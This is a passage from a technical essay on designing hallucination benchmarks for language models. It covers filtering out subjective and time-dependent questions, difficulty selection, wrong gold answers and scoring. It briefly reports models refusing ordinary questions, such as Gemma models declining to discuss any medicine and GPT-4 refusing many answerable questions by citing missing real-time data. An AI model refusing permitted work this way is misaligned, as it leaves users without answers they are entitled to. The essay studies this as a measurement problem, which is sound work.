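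The score is the false acceptance rate, the share of replies that treat the invented thing as real. For the mixed names, it was 11.48% for Llama 3.1 405B, 65.89% for GPT-4o and 94.74% for Mistral 7B. All three models did better on the invented businesses, events and brands, with rates of 2.28%, 18.74% and 77.98%.

A model can get a low rate by refusing to answer, without recognizing that something is invented. Two Gemma 2 models scored 0% on invented medicines because they refused to discuss any medicine, real or not. A builder can detect this by adding matching questions about real things, as Peng and colleagues did with their answerable questions. If a model declines both kinds equally often, its low rate is evidence only of caution.

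## Excluding subjective, disputed and predictive questions

A document can answer a question that has no settled answer. For example, a review that calls a restaurant "perfect for a date night" answers "Does the restaurant have a romantic vibe?", but another customer could disagree without getting any fact wrong. If the gold answer is "yes", the grader counts a "no" as a hallucination, even though the two answers differ only in taste.

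ANAH's objectivity check covered all these problems with a single yes-or-no verdict. Separating the problems helps, because some questions can be fixed by adding a date or a unit, while others have to be removed.

### Five faults

In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues sorted 458 search queries by whether the web pages found for them disagreed, and why. The first four examples in this table come from their work, and the last is about the invented lighthouse.

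| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | The answer depends on the taste or values of the person answering | Are humans fundamentally good or evil? |
| Disputed | Serious sources give answers that can't all be true | Is paracetamol more effective than placebo? |
| Ambiguous | The wording allows several answers, all of them correct | What is the meaning of CI in police? |
| Time-dependent | One answer is correct at any given moment, but it changes | How many exoplanets have been discovered? |
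| Predictive | The answer depends on something that hasn't happened yet | When will Skarrow Lighthouse open to visitors? |

To separate ambiguous questions from disputed ones, Cattan and colleagues had annotators consider whether one person could reasonably accept all the answers. For example, one person can accept that "CI" stands for both "confidential informant" and "circle inspector", but not that paracetamol both does and doesn't work better than a placebo.

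This test requires careful reading, because an ambiguous question can look disputed. Search snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955 for when Toyota "first came", but the full articles showed that these dates were correct for different events, such as the start of a company division and the release of the first cars.

Cattan and colleagues put subjective and disputed questions in one category. In their prompt, reprinted in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026), the category covers any "subjective or contentious topic". That suits a search assistant, which should summarize the different views in both cases. A benchmark builder has a reason to separate the two types, because new evidence can settle a disputed question but not a subjective one.

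One way to recognize a subjective question is to check whether the correct answer would change if someone else asked it. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that the correct answer to an objective question doesn't depend on the asker's identity, preferences, expertise or beliefs. Everyone who asks how tall a lighthouse is should get the same answer, but which lighthouse is best to visit depends on the asker's preferences.

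### How each fault distorts the score

On a subjective question, the score measures agreement with whoever wrote the gold answer. Suppose 10 of 100 questions ask for opinions on which people are evenly split. A model that answers all 10 will disagree with about five of the gold answers, which adds about five percentage points to its hallucination rate even though none of those answers is false.

Disputed questions reward overconfidence. The most accurate reply reports both sides, but a strict grader may well mark it incorrect because part of it contradicts the gold answer. A model that asserts only the gold answer's side gets full credit. Ambiguous questions penalize correct answers more directly. If a question asks what "CI" stands for and the gold answer is "confidential informant", a grader will mark "circle inspector" wrong even though it is also correct.

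The effect of time is the best measured. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined the time-dependent questions in five older benchmarks. One of them, SelfAware, released in 2023, still lists China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" loses a point. Jiang and colleagues searched the web for current answers in July 2025 and compared them with the gold answers. The share of time-dependent questions on which the two differed ranged from 24% in Natural Questions to 64% in BoolQ. GPT-4o mini gave the current answer and lost the point on 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the benchmark.

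Outdated answers probably don't explain all of this disagreement. People who checked a sample of the search results found that about 10% of the retrieved answers didn't match the evidence. The BoolQ figure is especially hard to accept because its questions have yes-or-no answers, so even random guessing would disagree with the gold answer only about half the time.

These percentages also cover only time-dependent questions. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) estimated that such questions make up 18% of Natural Questions and an average of about 10% across six benchmarks. If 24% of the answers to that 18% are out of date, about 4% of all gold answers in Natural Questions are wrong for this reason alone. The two teams identified time-dependent questions differently, so this figure is rough, but it exceeds the roughly 3% that Wei and colleagues estimated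 for all faults in SimpleQA.

Outdated documents cause a different problem in open-book tests. Without BoolQ's passages, Qwen2.5 7B matched the current answers 2.7 percentage points more often than the gold ones, but with the passages it matched the gold answers 12.2 points more often. Jiang and colleagues treat this as a harmful effect of old text. But if the passage is the agreed standard of truth, the model was right to follow it, and the question only needs to make clear that the answer should come from the passage.

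Questions about current facts can also make models decline more often. In *FanOutQA*, Zhu, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested models on questions that each require at least five Wikipedia articles. In the closed-book test, GPT-4 refused to answer 44% of them, while GPT-4 Turbo refused 5%. When refusing, the models often cited a lack of real-time data, even though the prompt gave the date. Part of the difference between the two models may therefore come from caution about dates rather than knowledge.

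### Subjective questions are often answerable

An answerability filter won't remove subjective questions. Bjerva, Bhutani and colleagues (2020) collected more than 10,000 questions for *SUBJQA* about hotels, restaurants, films, books, electronics and groceries. Crowdworkers read each question with one customer review and rated how far the question sought an opinion ("How good is this book?") rather than a fact ("is this a hard-cover?"). They then selected the shortest answer in the review or marked the question unanswerable.

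About 73% of the questions were subjective. The reviews answered about 65% of all the questions and about 70% of the subjective ones. These rounded figures imply the following breakdown:

| | Answerable | Unanswerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 51% | 22% | 73% |
| Factual | 14% | 13% | 27% |
| Total | 65% | 35% | 100% |

In this collection, subjective questions were more likely than factual ones to have an answer in the text, partly because Bjerva and colleagues built the questions from opinions that a program had extracted from reviews. Their standard for answerability was also looser than entailment, because a worker only had to find an answer in one review, and the next review might contradict it. Still, the table shows that a builder needs both filters, since even a perfect answerability filter would keep the 51% of questions that are answerable but subjective, and a perfect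 objectivity filter would keep the 13% that are factual but unanswerable.

The wording of a question usually shows whether it asks for an opinion. In about 97% of the question–answer pairs, the question and the answer were either both subjective or both factual. This supports ANAH's choice to show the objectivity judge only the questions, for matters of taste though not for disputes like the one about the blizzard.

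### Naming the source or the date

A builder can sometimes repair a question by asking what a particular source reported at a particular time. Suppose that the Skarrow passage dates from 2026 and also quotes a critic, Jonas Pell, who called the lighthouse Ida Morrell's finest work:

| Original question | Fault | Rewritten question | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is Ida Morrell's finest work? | Subjective | Which building did the critic Jonas Pell call Ida Morrell's finest work? | Skarrow Lighthouse |
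| When will Skarrow Lighthouse open to visitors? | Predictive | As of 2026, in what year did the harbor board plan to open Skarrow Lighthouse to visitors? | 2031 |
| Did Tomas Reed keep the Skarrow lamp lit throughout the blizzard of 1963? | Disputed | How many dark nights does the harbor board's log record at Skarrow Lighthouse during the blizzard of 1963? | Two |

The critic's judgment is still an opinion, but it is a fact that Pell expressed it. The question must name the source. "Which building do some critics consider Morrell's finest?" is no better than the original question, because other critics could support a different answer. The forecast can be handled the same way, but the question must also give a date because the board could postpone the opening.

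Questions about rankings need to specify both a source and a date. Pletenev and colleagues found a question in the benchmark MuSiQue that asks where a university stands "according to QS World University Rankings". This makes clear whose ranking to use but gives no year, so the answer went out of date. The gold answer from 2022 is 551–600, but by 2025 the university had risen to 350.

Questions about disputed historical causes are the hardest to repair. "Why did the Western Roman Empire fall?" has no agreed answer, and Cattan and colleagues class a lack of historical consensus as a conflict between sources. Adding "according to Edward Gibbon" identifies a source, but Gibbon's account takes several volumes, so any short gold answer would be one reader's summary. It is usually better to replace the question with one about something historians agree on, such as the date of a battle.

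A small addition is often enough to fix an ambiguous question. One FACTS question asks for the boiling point of triphosgene in degrees Celsius, and the gold answer accepts anything from 203 to 206. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 correct the grammar of their questions and add missing units without changing the answer. GPT-4 flagged questions it couldn't fix this way, and people reviewed all its suggestions.

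Rewriting can change what a question measures. A closed-book model might have learned a lot about the blizzard without having seen the harbor board's log, so the repaired question partly tests obscure knowledge. The rule used for Google's FACTS leaderboard seems sensible. Human annotators could fix a question only if a simple correction preserved what the user wanted to know, and another annotator had to approve the new version. Otherwise they discarded the question.

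### Filters in use

Zhu and colleagues started with 1,418 questions written by students and kept 1,034 after all their filters. In one filter, GPT-4 judged whether each question had a single correct answer at a fixed point in time, based on fact and not on personal feelings. It had to reason step by step before it replied yes or no. Questions that got a "no" went to a person for review instead of being deleted.

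This prompt is meant to reject both subjective questions, such as "Who are the five most famous celebrities?", and factual questions with a great many correct answers, such as "What are five inventions in the Industrial Revolution?" It deliberately allows time-dependent questions, and one published example asks for the ages of the five most-followed people on Instagram. To make this workable, Zhu and colleagues saved a copy of Wikipedia from November 20, 2023, and gave models that date. However, the filter's prompt specifies January 2024, so GPT-4 was judging the questions for a slightly different date.

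Some vague wording also survived. Another published question asks for the five "most popular" grape varieties in Bordeaux without stating whether popularity means area planted, wine sold or something else.

Akpinar and colleagues used two classifiers and kept a question only if both called it objective. One was a small statistical model trained on SubjQA and another labeled collection, with question embeddings as its input. The other was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a few worked examples in its prompt. They applied both to samples from existing datasets:

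| Dataset | Content | Sampled | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Biomedical research questions | 1,000 | 19.1% |
| GPQA | Expert-level science | 448 | 2.0% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 1,000 | 1.4% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| TabFact | Statements about tables | 1,000 | 0.5% |

The correct removal rate for TabFact is probably 0.5%. The published count of remaining statements is 895, which would mean 10.5% were removed, but the reported accuracy scores fit a total of 995.

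SimpleQA already required each question to have one answer, so its low figure suggests that the pair rarely rejects sound factual questions. PubMedQA is harder to interpret. Its answers are "yes", "no" or "maybe", and a typical question asks whether knee strength, stability and walking ability are related in Parkinson's disease. Many such questions may be open. A classifier trained partly on questions about hotels and groceries may also perform badly on medical ones. The totals don't show which explanation is right, so a builder who loses a fifth of a specialist set should read some of the rejected questions.

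Cheng and colleagues set rules for the form of each question in the FACTS leaderboard's closed-book test. Each question must concern one atomic fact, meaning a piece of information that can't be split into parts. It must have only one correct answer and make clear what kind of answer is required, such as a person or a place. The answer must be short, but not a yes or no, which a model could guess. The fact must either be permanent or come with a date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?"

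Three annotators checked every question against these rules and looked for evidence on the web. They rated an answer inaccurate if they found evidence both for and against it, so disputed questions fail even when the gold answer matches a reputable source. SimpleQA Verified also removed questions whose sources disagreed.

These rules can be hard to enforce. One published question is "cristian mijares record", and the gold answer is the boxer's 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. The question doesn't give a date, so the answer will be out of date if Mijares fights again.

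For the leaderboard's separate test of web search, three raters also judged whether each answer was likely to change in the next five years. A question stayed only if all three found its answer correct, unique and unlikely to change. Five years is a practical horizon, since few benchmarks stay in use much longer, but the raters still have to make a prediction. It is easier for them to recognize that a population figure will change than to foresee a change in the line of succession to a throne.

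Software can do some of this filtering. Pletenev and colleagues trained a small classifier to separate questions in seven languages by whether their answers are stable or change over time. Its average F1 score was 0.91, against 0.88 for the best of 12 prompted language models, 0.81 for GPT-4.1 and 0.64 for random guessing. It mislabeled stable questions as changing about twice as often as it missed changing ones, which is the better error when there are plenty of spare candidate questions.

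Many of the classifier's mistakes involved superlatives. It treated "What is the most popular social network in the world?" as stable and "What is the oldest currency?" as changing. It also treated the number of works by Stephen King, who is still writing, as fixed. To classify such questions correctly, a filter needs the current date and information on whether a person is alive, so a builder should supply both or check the questions by hand.

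### Scoring predictions

Prediction questions aren't useless, but they need a different kind of score. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, generate about 2,000 yes-or-no questions a day from 72 websites, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a given day will fall between 84 and 85°F. A language model removes those whose outcome nobody could verify from public evidence, along with trivial and unsafe ones. An AI agent then searches the web and estimates the probability that the event will happen. The next evening, a program looks up the outcome and calculates the Brier loss:

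Brier loss = (p − z)²

Here p is the agent's probability, and z is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower loss is better. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. An agent that answers 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while one that answers 1 has an expected loss of 0.3. The agent therefore does best by giving its honest estimate.

The usual hallucination grades have no category for an estimate such as a 70% chance of yes. A model that had to answer yes or no to many questions with those odds would do best to say yes every time, and it would be wrong 30% of the time. A grader would count the wrong answers as hallucinations, even though nobody could have done better with the evidence available.

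On average, 36% of the prediction questions had no retrievable outcome at the scheduled time, because a website was updated late or an event was postponed or canceled. Han and colleagues discarded these questions, which could bias the sample if delayed events differ from those that happen on time.

Once a document reports the outcome, a builder can put a predictive question in the past tense and treat it as factual. In a closed-book test, however, a model whose training data end before the event can still only predict the answer. Builders should therefore compare each event's date with the training cutoffs of the models they plan to test.

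### The questions people actually ask

One objection to this filtering is that people often ask contested, open or fast-changing questions, and a benchmark without them measures little about how a model handles them. Pletenev and colleagues began with real queries to a chat assistant and found that most had changing answers, so they added 1,449 generated questions with stable answers. The real queries came from internal testing of one product and may not be typical. Bjerva and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of product queries are subjective.

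Filtering can also make models look slightly better. On the sample from Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.9% of the stable questions correctly and 34.4% of the changing ones. If 18% of the questions are changing, removing them raises the model's accuracy from about 38.9% to 39.9%. Some of that gain may be a fair correction, because outdated gold answers probably account for part of the gap.

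The usual reason for excluding contested questions is that a grader needs a settled answer to compare with the model's. This justifies keeping them out of the main set, but not ignoring them. Cattan and colleagues grade the form of the reply as well as its content. The model should summarize the opposing views neutrally if a question is disputed, combine the compatible answers without presenting them as a debate if it is ambiguous, and prefer the most recent source if the answer depends on time. The models they tested often failed to do this, but improved substantially when the prompt told them to consider what kind of conflict was present.

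That is a workable test for models that can search, but its questions belong in a separate set, as with unanswerable questions. Averaging the results with those on factual questions would combine two different failures: stating something false and presenting one side of an argument as settled.

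## Selecting difficult questions

A question that every capable model answers correctly doesn't help to compare those models. Benchmark builders therefore look for difficult questions, but they use "difficult" for three separate properties. A question may look hard to a judge, it may concern a subject that few texts mention, or models may answer it incorrectly when tested.

These properties don't always go together. A plain question about a date, for example, can look easy and still defeat most models.

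### Opinions about difficulty

Asking a judge which questions are difficult takes the least work. GPT-4 chose ANAH's questions this way. Anyone using this method needs to know how well the judge's opinions predict which questions models will get wrong.

Alansari and Luqman (2026) asked contributors to *HalluScore*, a benchmark of questions in Arabic, to concentrate on topics that tend to make models hallucinate, such as common false beliefs, names, numbers and little-known facts. On 826 (72%) of the 1,153 questions that passed quality checks, at most two of the 17 models tested hallucinated. This suggests that people often fail to write difficult questions even when they try. It is only indirect evidence about a judge's ratings, because the contributors followed general guidance and didn't rate each question.

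People can also underestimate how difficult a question is for models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects questions that are easy for people but that some model had answered incorrectly. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. It looks easy, but several models got it wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in this benchmark, so it is weaker evidence about questions on text.

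A builder can test a judge by having it rate the difficulty of a few hundred candidate questions, having several models answer them, and comparing the failure rates at each rating. If models miss the questions rated 8 out of 10 no more often than those rated 3, the ratings don't help select difficult questions.

### Rare subjects

Models tend to know less about subjects that appear rarely in their training data. Outsiders usually can't count those appearances, so Bang and colleagues estimate them from links between Wikipedia pages. Their measure is harmonic centrality, which is high for a page that readers can reach from many other pages in a few clicks. The standard formula is:

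H(x) = sum of 1 / d(y, x) over all other pages y

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links a reader must follow to get from page y to page x. A page with no path to x adds 0. Suppose three pages link directly to an article about Skarrow Lighthouse, four more are two links away, and twelve are three links away. The article's centrality is 3 × 1 + 4 × 1/2 + 12 × 1/3 = 9.

Bang and colleagues sorted 44,754 Wikipedia pages with a "good quality" mark by centrality into ten bins, from 0 (hardest) to 9 (easiest). For each run of their short-answer test, they drew 500 pages at random from each bin, 5,000 in total. Because each run has the same mix of obscure and prominent pages, overall difficulty should stay about the same even though the questions are new. Over three runs, the models' results had an average standard deviation below 1.01%.

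Llama and Claude models refused more often on questions from the most obscure pages. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet hallucinated more on obscure pages when they did answer. Llama 3.1 405B hallucinated at a fairly constant rate across the bins, but it refused less and answered correctly more often as the pages became more prominent.

The mix of bins can therefore change a comparison between models. A set drawn only from obscure pages would probably widen the gap in hallucination rates between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. It would also leave fewer answers to grade. For this reason, Bang and colleagues used only bins 5 to 9 in their test of long answers, with 50 prompts from each bin.

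Harmonic centrality measures how prominent a page is, which doesn't always match how obscure the facts on it are. A randomly chosen section of the article on Paris might mention the architect of a minor bridge, and the name of a country can be easy to recall even if it comes from an obscure article. The "good quality" requirement probably also excludes many of Wikipedia's most obscure subjects, which tend to have short articles.

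Still, a builder can control rarity without consulting any model. This avoids most of the problems that come from selecting questions by their results.

### Questions that models get wrong

A difficulty filter keeps questions because chosen models fail them. The rules for FACTS Parametric, the closed-book test on Google's leaderboard, are among the strictest. Cheng and colleagues began with questions that reflected the interests of many users. Popular subjects tend to be easy, so they chose the least frequent topics that still qualified. The questions then went through four steps:

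1. Language models removed questions that broke the rules on form, such as the requirement for a single short answer.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a search tool, gave a provisional answer to each question. A question stayed only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported that answer.
3. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered from memory. A question stayed only if none of them matched the provisional answer.
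4. Three people checked each remaining question and its answer.

The finished set has 2,104 questions. Half are public, and Google keeps the other half private so that developers can't train on them.

FACTS Search tests whether models can find answers on the web. Its 1,884 questions come from four sources:

| Subset | Questions | Construction | Early difficulty filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Tail | 328 | People wrote questions that a single web search doesn't answer | Gemini 1.5 failed, even with search |
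| Wiki Two-Hop | 932 | A question about an obscure subject, with an indirect description in place of the name | None |
| Wiki Multi-Doc | 268 | Gemini combined facts from several related Wikipedia pages | Gemini failed, even with search |
| KG Hops | 356 | A chain of facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things | None |

Describing a person indirectly turns "What is the birthplace of John Lennon?" into "What is the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse?" This makes questions difficult without a difficulty filter. Gemini models of the time answered only 30% of the Wiki Two-Hop questions correctly without search and 38% with it.

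Three raters checked the answers to all the questions. Cheng and colleagues then removed any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, so that the test would measure how well a model searches. A model with different training data may still know some of the answers.

Alansari and Luqman used a more lenient rule, keeping a question if at least three of their 17 models hallucinated on it. This left 327 of the 1,153 questions. They studied which kinds of questions had caused hallucinations, including ones with false premises or easily confused names, and wrote 500 more like them. They added these without first testing them on models. All 17 models then answered the full set of 827.

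These rules also differ in what counts as a failure. FACTS Parametric keeps questions that no model answered correctly, so a question would presumably stay if all five models replied "I don't know". Alansari and Luqman do not count that reply as a hallucination. Their definition suits a hallucination benchmark better, because models with similar rates of correct answers can differ widely in how often they answer wrongly. On the finished FACTS Parametric set, GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and o4-mini answered 20.4%. But GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the questions and o4-mini declined 10.5%, so GPT-5 mini answered about 16% wrongly and o4-mini about 69%.

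### Keeping the hardest 60%

A builder can also rank the questions by difficulty and keep a fixed percentage, starting with the hardest. *OmniConfess* (Rong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) started with 5,900 examples from six existing benchmarks, covering text, images, audio and video. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them, and GLM-4 and a researcher assessed how severe the hallucinations in each answer were. The researchers then ranked the examples by severity and kept the hardest 60%, or 3,540.

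Selecting a fixed share of the examples produces a set of known size, but the set may include examples that the models answered well. If they hallucinated on only 40% of all the examples, a third of the "hardest 60%" would be ones they had answered well. Some of the selected examples do seem easy. On the 468 biomedical questions from PubMedQA, the much smaller model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored an F1 of 95.14 for "yes" answers and 80.21 on a measure that weights "yes" and "no" questions equally. It may have been trained on PubMedQA, but the result still shows that a question's rank can be a poor guide to its difficulty for another model.

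Two researchers audited the last 100 examples that made the cutoff for the set and the first 100 that didn't. They rated the answers as grounded, slightly hallucinated or materially hallucinated, without knowing which model had written each one. Rong and colleagues do not report what the audit found.

Even if its results were available, an audit near the cutoff would reveal little. The example ranked 3,540th should be about as hard as the one ranked 3,541st, so examples just above and below the cutoff would hardly differ whether the ranking was good or random. Comparing examples from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking would be more informative. The audit also covered the models' answers, but a separate check of the gold answers would have addressed a more serious problem with selecting failures, which is that a model may appear to fail because the gold answer is wrong.

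### How a difficulty filter collects wrong gold answers

The main objection to difficulty filters is that they select for mistakes in the benchmark itself. It has three premises:

1. Some gold answers are wrong before selection.
2. When the gold answer is wrong, a model that gives the true answer counts as failing.
3. The filter keeps questions that models fail.

If all three hold, and models fail questions with wrong gold answers more often than questions with correct ones, the share of wrong gold answers must rise.

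Suppose that 30 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong gold answers. A model fails 95% of these and 20% of the other 970. The filter keeps 28.5 questions with wrong gold answers, on average, and 194 sound ones:

share with wrong gold answers = 28.5 / (28.5 + 194) ≈ 13%

Selection has raised the error rate from 3% to 13%, so a perfect model would appear to hallucinate on about one question in eight.

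The starting figure of 3% is realistic. Wei and colleagues estimated a fault rate of about 3% for SimpleQA, and Bang and colleagues found that 2.8% of the gold answers they sampled weren't fully correct. The 95% is an assumption, and it would be lower if the model tended to make the same mistakes as the generator, for example because both had learned the same false claim.

The share of sound questions that the model fails matters most:

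| Sound questions the model fails | Questions kept from 1,000 | Share with wrong gold answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 514 | 5.6% |
| 20% | 223 | 12.8% |
| 5% | 77 | 37.0% |

Selecting questions that models fail also selects questions with wrong gold answers, and this problem gets worse as models improve. Requiring several models to fail has a similar effect, because five good models rarely all miss a sound question, but a single wrong gold answer can make all five fail.

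Measurements from real benchmarks are consistent with the argument, but none isolates the effect of selection. Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) while reconciling sources for SimpleQA Verified. Those questions came from a set chosen partly because they were difficult for GPT-4. Some of the removed questions may have had correct gold answers that another source contradicted. In DR Pixel, filters kept only questions that models failed, and reviewers then rejected 51.7% of these, often because the gold answer contradicted the paper.

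Selecting for difficulty also favors questions without a settled answer. One question kept in the set by Rong and colleagues asks whether a cat sitting on a suitcase looks happy. The gold answer is "yes". A model accurately described the cat's open eyes and upright ears but answered "no" and was marked wrong.

### What a later check must catch

The usual reply is that people check the questions after selection. Cheng and colleagues do this, as do Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) in *HeurekaBench*, a benchmark for AI systems that analyze biological data. Panigrahi and colleagues first remove questions that models can answer from memory, then review the rest by hand for invented content, duplicates and claims they haven't validated. Checking after selection also takes less work, because there are fewer questions to read.

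The check has to be very good. In the example with 1,000 candidates, reviewers would have to catch 79% of the wrong gold answers just to bring the error rate back down to 3%, and 93% to reach 1%. They also need to look for ambiguous questions and outdated gold answers, which can make good models fail too.

In FACTS Parametric, each annotator received the question, Gemini's provisional answer and the address of a web page that was supposed to support it. This could lead annotators to accept a plausible answer too quickly, so Cheng and colleagues instructed them to search the web instead of relying only on that page, and to reject an answer if they found no support for it. Every question also needed a Wikipedia page that confirmed its answer. These precautions are sensible, but the report on the leaderboard doesn't give the number of answers annotators rejected or corrected, which would have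 helped show how serious the problem was.

The five open-weight models failed each question because their replies didn't match its provisional gold answer. If annotators later correct that answer, some of the models may turn out to have been right, and the question may be easy. A builder should therefore compare the models' original replies with every corrected answer and drop the questions that no longer qualify.

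Reviewers can use agreement among models to find suspicious questions. NVIDIA's *Easiness and Hallucination Filtering*, a guide to software for building multiple-choice tests, describes a filter with two limits. In its sample settings, a question counts as too easy if more than 80% of one group of models choose the recorded answer. It counts as unreliable if fewer than 50% of another group do, and NVIDIA recommends that people review such questions.

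The default settings would be a poor choice for a hallucination benchmark because the software deletes the questions it considers unreliable and keeps the easy ones. The sample settings also use a single model for both tests. If that model gave the same answer each time, every question would count as either too easy or unreliable.

A better method would be to have the models answer each question twice, once from memory and once with the reference document, as some answerability checks do. A question that they miss from memory but answer correctly with the document is probably difficult and sound. If they miss it both times, a person should check the gold answer. The models may still share the generator's misreadings, but the comparison separates many wrong gold answers from real gaps in knowledge, without extra human labor for most questions.

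### Effects on rankings

Selection can also put some models at a disadvantage. Suppose that models A and B each answer half of the candidate questions correctly, and the builder keeps only those that A missed. A now scores 0 if it repeats its answers. B's score depends on how closely its mistakes follow A's:

B's expected accuracy = p × (1 − ρ)

Here p is the accuracy of both models before selection, and ρ is the correlation between their results. If their mistakes are unrelated, B still scores 50%. If B is closely related to A and ρ is 0.5, B scores 25%. So two equally good models can get very different scores because only one of them resembles the model used for selection.

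Models from the same developer tend to fail on the same questions. Alansari and Luqman measured an overlap of 69.8% between the hallucinations of two Qwen models, and 61.6% between those of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. They don't give a formula for overlap, but the Claude figure is well above what we would expect if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. Unrelated mistakes would give about 21% if shared hallucinations are divided by those made by at least one of the models, or 33% to 36% if they are divided by those of one model. Part of the measured overlap arises because questions vary in difficulty, so it overstates the effect of a common developer.

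The overlap between GPT-5 and most other models was often below 35%, which Alansari and Luqman interpret as a sign that GPT-5 fails on more distinctive questions. The low overlap may be partly due to the difference in hallucination rates. GPT-5 hallucinated on 25.15% of the questions and Noon, an Arabic model, on 85.01%. Even if Noon had hallucinated on every question that GPT-5 did, the shared questions would be only 30% of those on which at least one of the two models hallucinated.

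Requiring several models to fail introduces a bias of its own. The rule that at least three of 17 models must hallucinate removes any question that only GPT-5 and one other model missed, but keeps one that three weak models missed. This could make a strong model with unusual mistakes look better than it is, though the 500 untested questions should weaken the effect. The published results combine the filtered and untested questions. Separate scores would show whether the rankings differ.

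Cheng and colleagues reduce this bias by using open-weight models to select questions for a leaderboard of proprietary ones, so the filter could not have included any of the 15 models in their results. This doesn't remove the bias completely, because open-weight and proprietary models can share a developer or training data. Google, for example, makes both the open-weight Gemma models and the proprietary Gemini models.

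Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the provisional answers for FACTS Parametric. If it made a mistake that the annotators missed, other Gemini models might give the same wrong answer from memory and get credit for it. The questions may also favor subjects that Gemini can research well, since annotators discarded questions whose answers they couldn't easily correct.

Human checking is the main safeguard here too, and the provisional answers came from searches instead of from Gemini's memory. The scores don't settle the matter:

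| Model | FACTS Parametric | FACTS Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.5% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 60.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the answers for one test and beat GPT-5 on it. It lost to GPT-5 on the test that used Gemini models to select difficult questions. We would expect this pattern from biased selection, but GPT-5 may just be better at using search. Belonging to the Gemini family didn't help Gemini 2.5 Flash much on FACTS Parametric. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored above GPT-5 on SimpleQA Verified, where people wrote the original answers.

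Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades the replies. Cheng and colleagues compared its grades with those of a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 and found the same ranking. This supports the grading but doesn't test the provisional answers. A builder could test those by having another developer's model supply them for part of the set and checking whether the ranking changes.

### Failures by chance

Most models choose their words partly at random, so a model can miss a question that it usually answers correctly. A filter that relies on one try will keep some of these questions. Suppose that a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 800 questions correctly and a 20% chance on each of another 200:

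| Rule | Usually right | Usually wrong | Total kept | Accuracy on the next try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails its only try | 80 | 160 | 240 | 43% |
| Fails all of three tries | 1 | 102 | 103 | 21% |

When questions are selected after a single try, a third of them are ones the model usually gets right. The model then scores 43% on the finished test, which could look like progress since selection even though the model has not changed. With three tries, almost all of these chance failures disappear.

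*Humanity's First Exam* shows that a single try can miss a model's inconsistency. Kelly and colleagues arranged their 544 questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try, but all four attempts succeeded in 80.5% to 92.4% of groups, with an average of 85.8%. Each of these models succeeded at least once in every group.

If a model answers correctly 97% of the time and its failures are independent, it gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The measured average is close to that. It would have been close to 97% if the failures had been concentrated in a few groups of questions that the models always failed. So for these models, failing one variant seems to be weak evidence that they will fail the next. These questions test simple reasoning and perception, though, and failures of memory may be more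 persistent.

Using several models also reduces the role of chance, but how much depends on how many of them must fail. Suppose every model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, and their failures are independent. The chance that all five of the models used for FACTS Parametric miss it is one in 100,000. The chance that at least three of 17 miss it, as Alansari and Luqman require, is about 24%. Alansari and Luqman set most models to give their most probable answer, which removes much of the randomness. A model can still be sensitive to small changes in wording, so it is worth rephrasing each question before counting a failure.

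Repeated tries take extra computation and also require a better check of the gold answers. A strict rule that keeps only the questions a model fails every time removes chance failures, but it keeps questions with wrong gold answers, because the model is marked wrong on those every time.

### Hallucination rates in ordinary use

A set of failures can't show how often a model hallucinates in everyday use. The HalluScore results make it possible to put a limit on the difference. The 17 models hallucinated false facts on an average of 57.9% of the finished set. In the pool of 1,153 questions before selection, no more than two of the 17 hallucinated on each of the 826 rejected questions. Even if all 17 had hallucinated on every one of the 327 others, the average for the pool would have been:

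(826 × 2/17 + 327) / 1,153 ≈ 37%

So selection and the 500 questions that Alansari and Luqman designed to be difficult together raised the average by at least 21 percentage points. The real increase was probably larger, because it is unlikely that every model failed on every selected question.

According to the University of Sydney (2026), Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, includes only questions that leading models failed to answer correctly in testing. This selection partly explains why models scored poorly when the benchmark was released in early 2025.

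Defenders of difficulty filters can accept this objection, since a filtered set is meant to compare models. The scores are misleading only if someone presents them as the chance that a chatbot's next answer is false.

A builder who keeps a random sample of the rejected questions as a separate set can test a model on difficult questions and also estimate its hallucination rate for the whole pool of candidates. Suppose a filter keeps 20% of the candidates, and a model hallucinates on 60% of those and on 5% of the sample from the rejected ones. Its estimated rate for the whole pool is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%. This rate applies to ordinary use only if the candidates resemble the questions people ask.

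### How long the difficulty lasts

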